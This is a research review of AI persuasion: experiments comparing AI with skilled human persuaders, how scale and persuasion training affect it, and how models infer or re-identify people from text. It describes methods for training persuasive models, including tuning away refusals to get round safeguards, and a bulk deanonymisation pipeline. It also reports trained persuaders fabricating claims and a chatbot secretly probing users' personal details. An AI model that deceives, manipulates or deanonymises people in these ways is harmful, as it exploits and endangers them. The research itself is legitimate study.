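Hackenburg and colleagues compared skilled people with AI as persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans for each before collecting the data. The first three used the basic design described in the first section, with both AI and human persuaders and ten British policy proposals as topics. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not learn whether their partner was human.

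The AI side consisted of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with instructions to persuade by giving information. The human side had four groups:

| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000, 4 days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
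| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000, 3 weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policy proposals, voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

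AI moved people by about 13 points on average, roughly one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. Its lead over them has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A group average could hide a few people who were better than AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The best scored 9.9 points, 4 points below AI. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, because a persuader with about 20 conversations can do well by luck. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI (some debaters had two estimates), but luck alone would have produced about 16.

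In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and AI increased them by 21.3%. The difference was 14.7 points, or about 15 pence per person. AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and the people who gave after talking to AI also gave more.

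Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. This is fair, because giving up part of a windfall from a researcher is easier than signing up to a monthly payment. Still, the experiment shows that AI's lead can extend to what people do, not just what they say in a survey.

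### Coaching people and slowing AI down

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what AI would have written in their place at any point.

After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, to 9.7, but this was not statistically significant. Compared only with AI in the same experiment, they were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

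Limiting the length and speed of AI's replies made more difference. In the first experiment, the elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write one, while AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a version of AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

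When limited to human speed and length, AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after the debaters had studied its methods. Its advantage came from being able to write far more in the same conversation. That advantage would matter in real use, since an AI can write this much in millions of conversations and there is no reason to slow it down. The rules may also have held the humans back. Nobody could paste in text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Debaters who could paste in prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap.

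### Do more claims persuade more?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's extra output mattered because it contained more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Slowing AI down mostly lowered listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining gap between AI and humans was not statistically significant.

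The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners mostly could not tell which persuaders were giving them false information. This bears on whether AI was persuading or manipulating them, because people can hardly check 37 claims in 14 minutes, even if the claims look like reasons they could check.

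The researchers name three possible explanations that their data cannot distinguish:

- Each further claim might add a little to the effect.
- More claims might make it likelier that a listener comes across the one that suits them best.
- People might treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

The second explanation matters most for the forecast about personal data, because it would mean that making many claims can substitute for tailoring. An AI that doesn't know which argument will suit a listener can present them all and let the listener respond to the right one. If this explanation is right, personal data should help more when a persuader can make only a few claims than when it can make 37.

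The model of tailoring in the previous section suggests that a better chance of including a claim that fits the listener can't fully explain why AI persuades more when it makes more claims. Suppose only the best-fitting claim counts, and the effects of claims on a listener follow a normal distribution. Going from 12 claims to 37 raises the expected maximum by 0.5 standard deviations, from about 1.63 to 2.13. For that to account for the 4.2 points that AI lost when restricted, the standard deviation would have to be about 4.2 / 0.5 = 8.4 points. The best of 37 claims would then beat the average claim by 8.4 × 2.13 ≈ 18 points. But AI's total effect in that experiment was about 14 points, so an average claim would have to push people about 4 points the wrong way. It is more likely that the effects of extra claims add up, or that the number of claims itself impresses people.

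The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to only about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters persuaded more with each claim, or something else about long, fast replies explains part of AI's lead. The experiment can't show which, because the restriction changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together.

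Other experiments support parts of the claim-density account. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher who compared GPT-4 with human persuaders reports that the model made more arguments and wrote eight sentences for every two a human wrote. It could also give practical help, such as recommending specific vegan brands. Liu and colleagues reported that Claude wrote about 70 words per question while humans wrote 14, but that the best predictor of its lead was its use of extremely confident words, such as "completely" and "totally". Such words do not explain AI's lead in the later contest with experts, where it used them less often than humans did and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead.

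Chen and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that more evidence always makes a chatbot more persuasive. An instruction to rely on information made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but made GPT models much less persuasive. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The strongest predictor of persuasion was whether the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, but chatbots may suggest this more often to people who are already being persuaded. The researchers also rated the prominence of evidence on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than counting claims, and nearly all their chatbots wrote at length. The results therefore don't show what happens when a persuader can make only a third as many claims.

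None of these explanations requires detailed knowledge of the listener. In the contest with experts, the AI was told to provide information rather than exploit personal data, and eleven of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis involved no personalisation. Human persuaders who reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts were no more effective than those who led with information. According to UBC Science, the people compared with GPT-4 were better than it was at finding out about the person they were talking to. The best evidence that AI can beat experts therefore supports Altman's forecast but not the stronger version about personal data.

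### Do people argue back?

People may also be less resistant when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their view. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought it was a chatbot changed their minds more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

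The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone else's mind but see little chance of changing a machine's, so they argue with it less. Arguing with a person makes them think of more reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief. In Tomaino's tests of this explanation, AI's advantage shrank when participants heard that it could be persuaded and when they had the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when they received a single message that they could not answer, since there was then no argument to avoid.

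This effect probably played little part in the contest with experts, because participants did not learn who was human. Hackenburg and colleagues instead suspect that people resisted little because AI's long, rapid messages left them less opportunity to think of objections. If both effects are real, their experiments may underestimate AI's lead in ordinary use, where people usually know that they are talking to a chatbot. The lead may not grow in the same way on political questions, however, because political loyalties are harder to give up than preferences about exercise. Liu and colleagues also observed a decline in trust, which suggests that people start resisting once they catch an AI arguing for something false.

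### Which sense of "superhuman" fits?

At least in written conversation, AI has met the lowest standard, which is to be more persuasive than ordinary people. It beat them by a wide margin on policy questions and by a smaller margin in a quiz where both sides had money at stake.

The contest with experts suggests that AI has also passed the second standard for one kind of persuasion, short text conversations between strangers. The debaters had weeks to prepare, a choice of topics and a financial reason to win, yet none clearly did better than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their recruits. They also tested only text, but they doubt that this handicapped the humans much, because other researchers have found that video is only slightly more persuasive than text.

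Linch rates AI lower, somewhere between the median person and the median professional. His definition of persuasion includes building relationships, shaping what whole societies take for granted and inventing new ideologies, and he gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world than to what he calls contrived experiments. But he may see little of it because few people have used AI to persuade, or because AI has trouble getting attention, rather than because it argues badly. His ranking is a reasonable guess about persuasion in general, and it does not contradict the result of the narrower contest, which he accepts.

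The contest's conditions favoured both human and AI persuaders. The listeners were paid volunteers, so they had a reason to read long messages from a stranger. When the researchers contacted them again months later, their opinions had mostly moved back, although AI kept a small lead. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much persuasion happens between people who already know each other, such as friends or a doctor and a patient, and that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the listener trusts.

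Nobody has shown that AI meets the third standard, which is changing minds that no human could change. AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, but none of these experiments tested it on people whom skilled humans had already failed to persuade.

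## Do larger and better-trained models persuade more?

The contest with experts tested the leading models of 2025 and 2026, but the forecast is about later models. How much more persuasive they will be depends on how much of the gain comes from scale and how much from post-training.

The first large test of scale was *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), in which 24 language models wrote 720 short arguments on ten American political issues. Each of 25,982 participants read a single argument, written by a model or a human, or read nothing. The researchers measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. They gave the open models (those that anyone can download and modify) the same post-training so that differences in it would not distort the comparison.

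A message from a model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved opinions by 5.8 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. Each further point therefore requires a model about 2.2 times as large, and a tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10), whatever the starting size. Going from 70 billion parameters to 700 billion adds only as much as going from 7 billion to 70 billion.

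Even this trend may overstate how much size increases the persuasiveness of the largest models. If Claude 3 Opus has 300 billion parameters, as the researchers assumed, the trend implies a lead of nearly 5 points over a model with 7 billion. But its lead over one such model, Qwen1.5-7B, was not statistically significant in a direct comparison.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found a likely reason for the trend. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the side it was assigned. Small models often failed these checks, while the largest never did. Once the researchers adjusted for these scores, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. They therefore expected the persuasiveness of single messages to level off soon, at about 12 points, but warned that training a model specifically to persuade might raise that ceiling.

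### Scale in conversation

In a conversation, a capable model can do more than write one competent argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, describes three experiments with 19 models and 707 political positions. The experiments had 76,977 participants, all British adults, though people who took part more than once were counted each time. They followed the basic design described in the first section, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions.

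Conversations persuaded people more than written messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6.

This time the researchers measured scale by the amount of computation (compute) used in a model's initial training. Across all the models without persuasion training, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. The researchers had given some of these, all open models, identical post-training on ordinary conversations, which makes the effect of scale easiest to isolate. Among those models, a tenfold increase added 1.83 points.

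Among models that had received their developers' own post-training, the estimate was only 0.32 points, and its interval ran from −1.18 to 1.85. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that persuasiveness increases with scale. That is right for the whole range of models, but scale is a poor guide to which leading model will persuade best:

| Model | Estimated compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect (points) |
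|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 12 | 9.1 |

If persuasion followed the trend of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, Grok 3 would have beaten the newer GPT-4o by about 1.7 points, but it finished 2.7 points behind. The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differ only in their post-training, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison in the third experiment. Gaining that much from scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute.

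Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions. If the company was only trying to make a better general assistant, the result weakens the idea that post-training makes a model more persuasive only when developers intend it to. A developer could accidentally release a noticeably more persuasive model, and nobody could predict this from the model's size.

### Training a model to persuade

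The researchers behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion* also trained models for persuasion on purpose. They used two methods:

1. They collected conversations from the first experiment, together with each participant's opinion before and after.
2. For the first method, imitation, they selected about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and trained models to write replies like those.
3. For the second method, they trained a reward model, itself a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations. It learned to predict from a conversation so far how much the participant's opinion would change.
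4. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. The system sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

They tested a small and a large version of the open model Llama 3.1 with each method alone, with both and with neither. The reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. Imitation added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and combining the methods brought no extra benefit.

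With the reward model, the small Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. However, the full system wasn't small and still depended on a commercial model, because a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose between the drafts the small Llama wrote.

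The same method helped models that already had extensive post-training from their developers much less. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. This is probably because these models write very similar replies each time, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. In the second section's formula for tailoring, this corresponds to a small s, the spread between messages. Under that formula's assumptions, choosing from 1,000 drafts instead of 12 would only about double the gain.

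The researchers consider their result a lower limit because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same instructions. A reward model that could also choose between a story, a statistic and a moral appeal would have more varied drafts to select from. This would not necessarily require any information about the listener, and personal data added only the 0.43 points mentioned earlier.

A later experiment reached the opposite result on imitation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to persuade. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer arguments that had changed more minds. In a test with 835 Americans, the imitation stage increased attitude change by 0.30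 standard deviations. The preference stage added 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

These findings may be compatible because the models started from such different points. Training on ordinary arguments can improve a model that has just been trained on conspiracy websites more than one that can already hold a competent conversation. The preference stage also reused the arguments from the imitation stage, so it added little new information. But there is reason to be cautious about the whole experiment, because texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral texts, which conflicts with most other research, and Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their plans in advance.

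### Facts, true and false

A few sentences of instructions can increase persuasion about as much as a reward model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more detailed ones. The most effective, which told the model to provide facts and evidence, raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, an increase of 27%. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, worked worse than the basic instruction. Both approaches fit the conversation to the person, so their weaker results are some evidence against the part of the forecast that relies on personal data, at least for the models of early 2025.

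The instruction to give facts also led models to make more fact-checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation under this instruction, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

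Models that made more claims also made more false ones. The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its accuracy was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while imitation raised it by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive.

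When the researchers told the large Llama to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims may not be what persuaded people. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model pushed to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, a model that knows more could make as many claims with fewer errors, and the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy might weaken as models improve.

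To estimate how persuasive the methods could be when combined, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

Whether telling a model to give facts makes it more persuasive depends on the model. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, in November 2025, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain in supporters from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

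The answer also depends on the goal. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. Their second experiment compared eight strategies. Providing facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, while an instruction that let the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7. Training a model to change opinions might therefore not make it better at changing what people do.

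### What 100 times more compute would add

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* puts the effect of a leading model at 10.6 points. For a rough forecast, the table adds the gain from 10 or 100 times more compute, using each of the paper's three estimates of the trend.

| Estimate based on | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Effect with 10 times the compute | Effect with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
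| All models | 1.59 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Models with developers' own post-training | 0.32 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

Even on the most favourable of these estimates, a hundredfold increase in compute adds less than 4 points. On the first estimate, doubling the effect to 21.2 points would take almost 5 million times as much compute. If scale were the only way to make AI more persuasive, its lead over human persuaders would grow slowly, and Altman's forecast would have to rely on the lead that AI already has.

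This trend is a weak guide to models released since then. It counts only the compute used in initial training, so a model that gains new abilities through long post-training stays at the same point on the scale. More efficient training methods can also produce a better model from the same compute. However, the researchers note that there may be psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded, so gains could shrink sooner than the trend predicts.

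In the first two experiments of the later contest with experts, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points, almost exactly what the first estimate gives for 100 times the compute. The match is probably a coincidence. Hackenburg and colleagues always told the AI to provide information, which had added about 2.3 points in the earlier research. Their conversations were also longer, and debaters had picked the topics for being easy to argue. Given these differences, newer models may have contributed little to the larger effect.

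Chen and colleagues concluded that recent gains in general ability had made models substantially more persuasive. Their main reason is that the 2025 models beat campaign advertisements, while an earlier experiment with an older model had found no significant difference. But the models' ranking in their study does not follow general ability closely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Grok 4 scored roughly twice as high as an OpenAI model released three months earlier, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models in the second experiment. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 changed the share of people on its side by 10.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16.7. Claude models came first in both experiments, which suggests that something in how a company trains its models affects persuasion more than exam scores do.

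A model's ability might matter more in longer exchanges. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models tried to persuade a listener simulated by a small Llama model, which answered on a seven-point scale. Average gains from a single message ranged from almost nothing to 0.23 points. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1, one of the larger models, gained 1.27 points. People may not respond to a capable model in the same way as the simulated listener.

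### Has anyone used reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model described above only chose between drafts, and its choices did not change the model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning could in principle improve replies more than this selection did, because it can train a model to write replies that it would otherwise almost never have drafted.

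In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's score was essentially the total rise in that probability. With a sceptical juror that started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor model and from 37 to 86 for another, out of a possible 90.

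The trained prosecutors also made more than six fabricated claims per trial, up from about one, and became worse at recognising their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues got the best compromise between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, examples of honest argument and penalties for misconduct. The gains in persuasion may reflect the simulated juror's weaknesses more than general persuasive skill, since a model that practises against one listener can learn what works on that listener. For example, the prosecutors learned to use the phrase "I urge you to update your belief", which seems unlikely to work as well on a person.

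Meta has used reinforcement learning on real people's behaviour to get more clicks on advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, took past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which version had drawn more clicks. They then used its scores to train a model that suggests wording to advertisers. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those who had this model got clicks on about 3.3% of views, compared with about 3.1% for those whose model had only learned to imitate good advertisements, a relative increase of 6.7%.

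The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 1% to 13%, so the true benefit could be very small. A click also shows interest rather than a change of mind. But the model had only 7 billion parameters and learned from a single batch of old data. Jiang and colleagues expect that a system that kept learning from the results of its own advertisements could adapt to new trends and perhaps discover some.

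No published experiment appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a model on how far real people's opinions move in conversation. The cost of the data is not the obstacle, since 56,283 ten-minute conversations at the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed would cost about $190,000, or 0.2% of the $100 million budget that Barnes imagined for a serious attempt. The measured gains from persuasion training therefore come from a small effort by academic and government researchers, and are weak evidence of what a large company could achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of the transcripts from their contest with experts, partly because others could use them, if labelled with changes of opinion, to train persuasive models.

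## What can an AI infer about a person from ordinary text?

The training methods and instructions described so far need little or no information about the listener. The forecast's claims about personal data, however, depend on software being able to learn how people differ. Much of the evidence on this ability comes from privacy research, which measures how much a model can deduce about people from what they write.

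Suppose someone posts this comment on a forum in 2026, under a made-up name:

> Clamming after handover this morning, didn't even get out of my scrubs. Bus took half an hour to crawl past the Angel. Mind, I got my first Saturday job the year they put that up and I still think it's canny.

A reader can work out a good deal from it:

1. "Clamming" (very hungry) and "canny" (good) are dialect words from north-east England. There, "the Angel" almost certainly means the Angel of the North, a steel sculpture beside a main road in Gateshead, so the writer probably lives or works nearby.
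2. The sculpture went up in 1998. British teenagers often start Saturday jobs at 14 to 16, which would make the writer about 42 to 44.
3. Scrubs and a morning handover suggest the end of a night shift in a hospital. The writer could be a doctor, but hospitals employ more nurses, so "nurse" is the best guess.
4. Nothing in the comment reveals the writer's sex. Most British nurses are women, so the best guess is a woman.

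The last guess relies entirely on how common an answer is in the population, which is called a base rate. Anyone who knows the region could make the same deductions, but a language model can make them for millions of people at little cost.

### Facebook likes and base rates

Early work inferred personal attributes without using text. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who had a median of 68 Likes each. They compressed the table of who liked what into 100 underlying patterns and used these to predict each person's characteristics. Obvious clues were rare. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, and liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of a high intelligence score.

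When given one gay man and one straight man, the program correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, the figure was 85%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Finding the gay men in a crowd is much harder, because only 4.3% of the men in the data counted as gay. If the program's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, a result of 88% means it can classify about 80% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men but also about 194 of the 957 straight men, so about 85% of the men it flagged would be straight. A program that labeled every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time without using any information about the men.

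### Language models as investigators

Ten years later, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes of each user. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three was right 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%).

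Two of the researchers had produced the correct answers by reading every profile. They could see which forum each comment came from, information the models did not have, and could search the web in difficult cases. The work took them 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took less than half an hour and cost about $20.

The 85.5% figure covers only facts that the two researchers could work out themselves. They were at least fairly certain of 1,066 facts of a possible 4,160 (eight for each of 520 people), even though they had picked forums where people were likely to reveal them. The result shows that GPT-4 could nearly match a human investigator, but not that it would correctly infer 85% of such facts about a randomly chosen Reddit user.

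Given the same comments, the smallest version of Llama 2 was right 51% of the time and the largest 66%, both well below GPT-4. For facts like these, more capable models can infer more from the same amount of personal data, as the forecast requires.

### What chatbot conversations give away

People tell chatbots things they might not post on a forum. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. They then removed every message in which a user openly stated a detail such as their age, sex or religion, and asked the open model Llama 3.3 to infer three facts about 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The table compares the model's accuracy, calculated from the paper's results for each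 group, with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

| Fact | Commonest answer | Accuracy of always giving it | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | India | 43% | 81% |
| Sex | Male | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 25–34 | 40% | 52% |

The model inferred sex with 76% accuracy, close to its 81% for country but only 10 points better than calling everyone a man. High scores are less impressive for attributes with few possible answers, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes are easier to infer.

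The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, largely because they had asked about technical subjects, and it often guessed that Nigerians and Pakistanis who wrote fluent English were in the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A persuader relying on these guesses would do worst with people who are unusual for their group, which is where individual data ought to help most.

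A single conversation can reveal a lot about a person. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from one chat about mental health. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made pleasant conversation while secretly trying to learn where the user lived, their age and their sex. Over 224 conversations, 59% of its guesses were right, but GPT-4 played the users as well, so real people might reveal more or less.

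### Putting a name to a writer

Re-identification means linking anonymous or pseudonymous text to a particular person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, an AI agent with web search named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person.

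To search in bulk, they used a method with four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the 100 accounts most similar to a given LinkedIn profile.
3. One model picks the likeliest match, and a stronger model checks it.
4. The system reports only matches in which it has enough confidence.

The system searched about 89,000 accounts and found 45% of the people when the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of its reported matches were correct. Without the third step it found 4.4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues warn that the rates may be lower for ordinary users, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page were not trying hard to stay anonymous.

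Newer models are even better at identifying people from text. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model write interviews based on public information about 822 real people, without naming them. The best AI agents identified 47% to 48% of these people. On a sample of 143 interviews whose subjects had been identified by at least one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%.

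All 822 people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves, so they were unusually easy to find. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4%. Most interviewees either had too little public information about themselves for this kind of search or did not mention it in the interview.

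### Why personality is harder

A person's location and age are facts that someone could look up, but personality has to be measured, usually with a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Values and moral concerns, such as how much weight a person gives to loyalty, also have to be measured.

Kosinski and colleagues' predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with people's real ages, but only 0.43 with openness and 0.40 with extraversion. For the other three Big Five traits, the correlation was 0.30 or lower. A meta-analysis described in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five traits across studies of social media data. If the predictions and the trait both follow bell curves, a program with a correlation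 of 0.40 puts a person on the correct side of the average about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Part of the problem is that the questionnaire is noisy. When people took Kosinski and colleagues' openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. If random error explains all of that inconsistency, even a perfect measure of openness would correlate with scores from a single test at only √0.50 ≈ 0.71. Dividing the 0.43 correlation between Likes and test scores by 0.71 suggests that the Likes correlated with openness itself at about 0.61, not far below the questionnaire's 0.71.

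Weaker results remain weak after this correction. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The best correlation with any Big Five score was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. Correcting for a questionnaire as noisy as the openness test would raise 0.25 to only about 0.35. In a further test, GPT-4o mini's correlations improved when it was given 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 100, but the full transcript didn't improve them further. The models' answers hardly changed from one run to the next, so their errors were mostly not random.

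Other kinds of text have given better results. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a model that was trained on more than 3 million job interviews and reached an average correlation of 0.37. That is about as accurate as predictions from Facebook Likes, which suggests that better text analysis has not yet improved inferences about personality as much as those about place and age.

A model can also look accurate by guessing that everyone is near the average. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), a model inferred the personalities of 46 web users with an average error of 0.945 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Assigning everyone the published population averages gave a smaller error, 0.836 points, even though that method can't distinguish between people. The model's guesses were no better at this, with a correlation of about zero with the true scores.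 *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) found the same pattern, with many models predicting personality scores close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though only for some traits. For tailoring, the correlation matters more than the average error because a persuader needs to know how people differ.

### Simulating a whole person

Some researchers build a "digital twin" of a person instead of inferring individual traits. The twin is a model given the person's interview or survey answers and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. In 2024 Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how accurately the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin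 matches 68%, the twin's score is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the twins' scores on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' opinions and behaviour. Twins given only basic demographic facts scored 0.74. Twins given only the two-hour interview scored 0.83, which is 0.09 higher, and twins given both interview and survey data scored 0.86. On economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 0.66.

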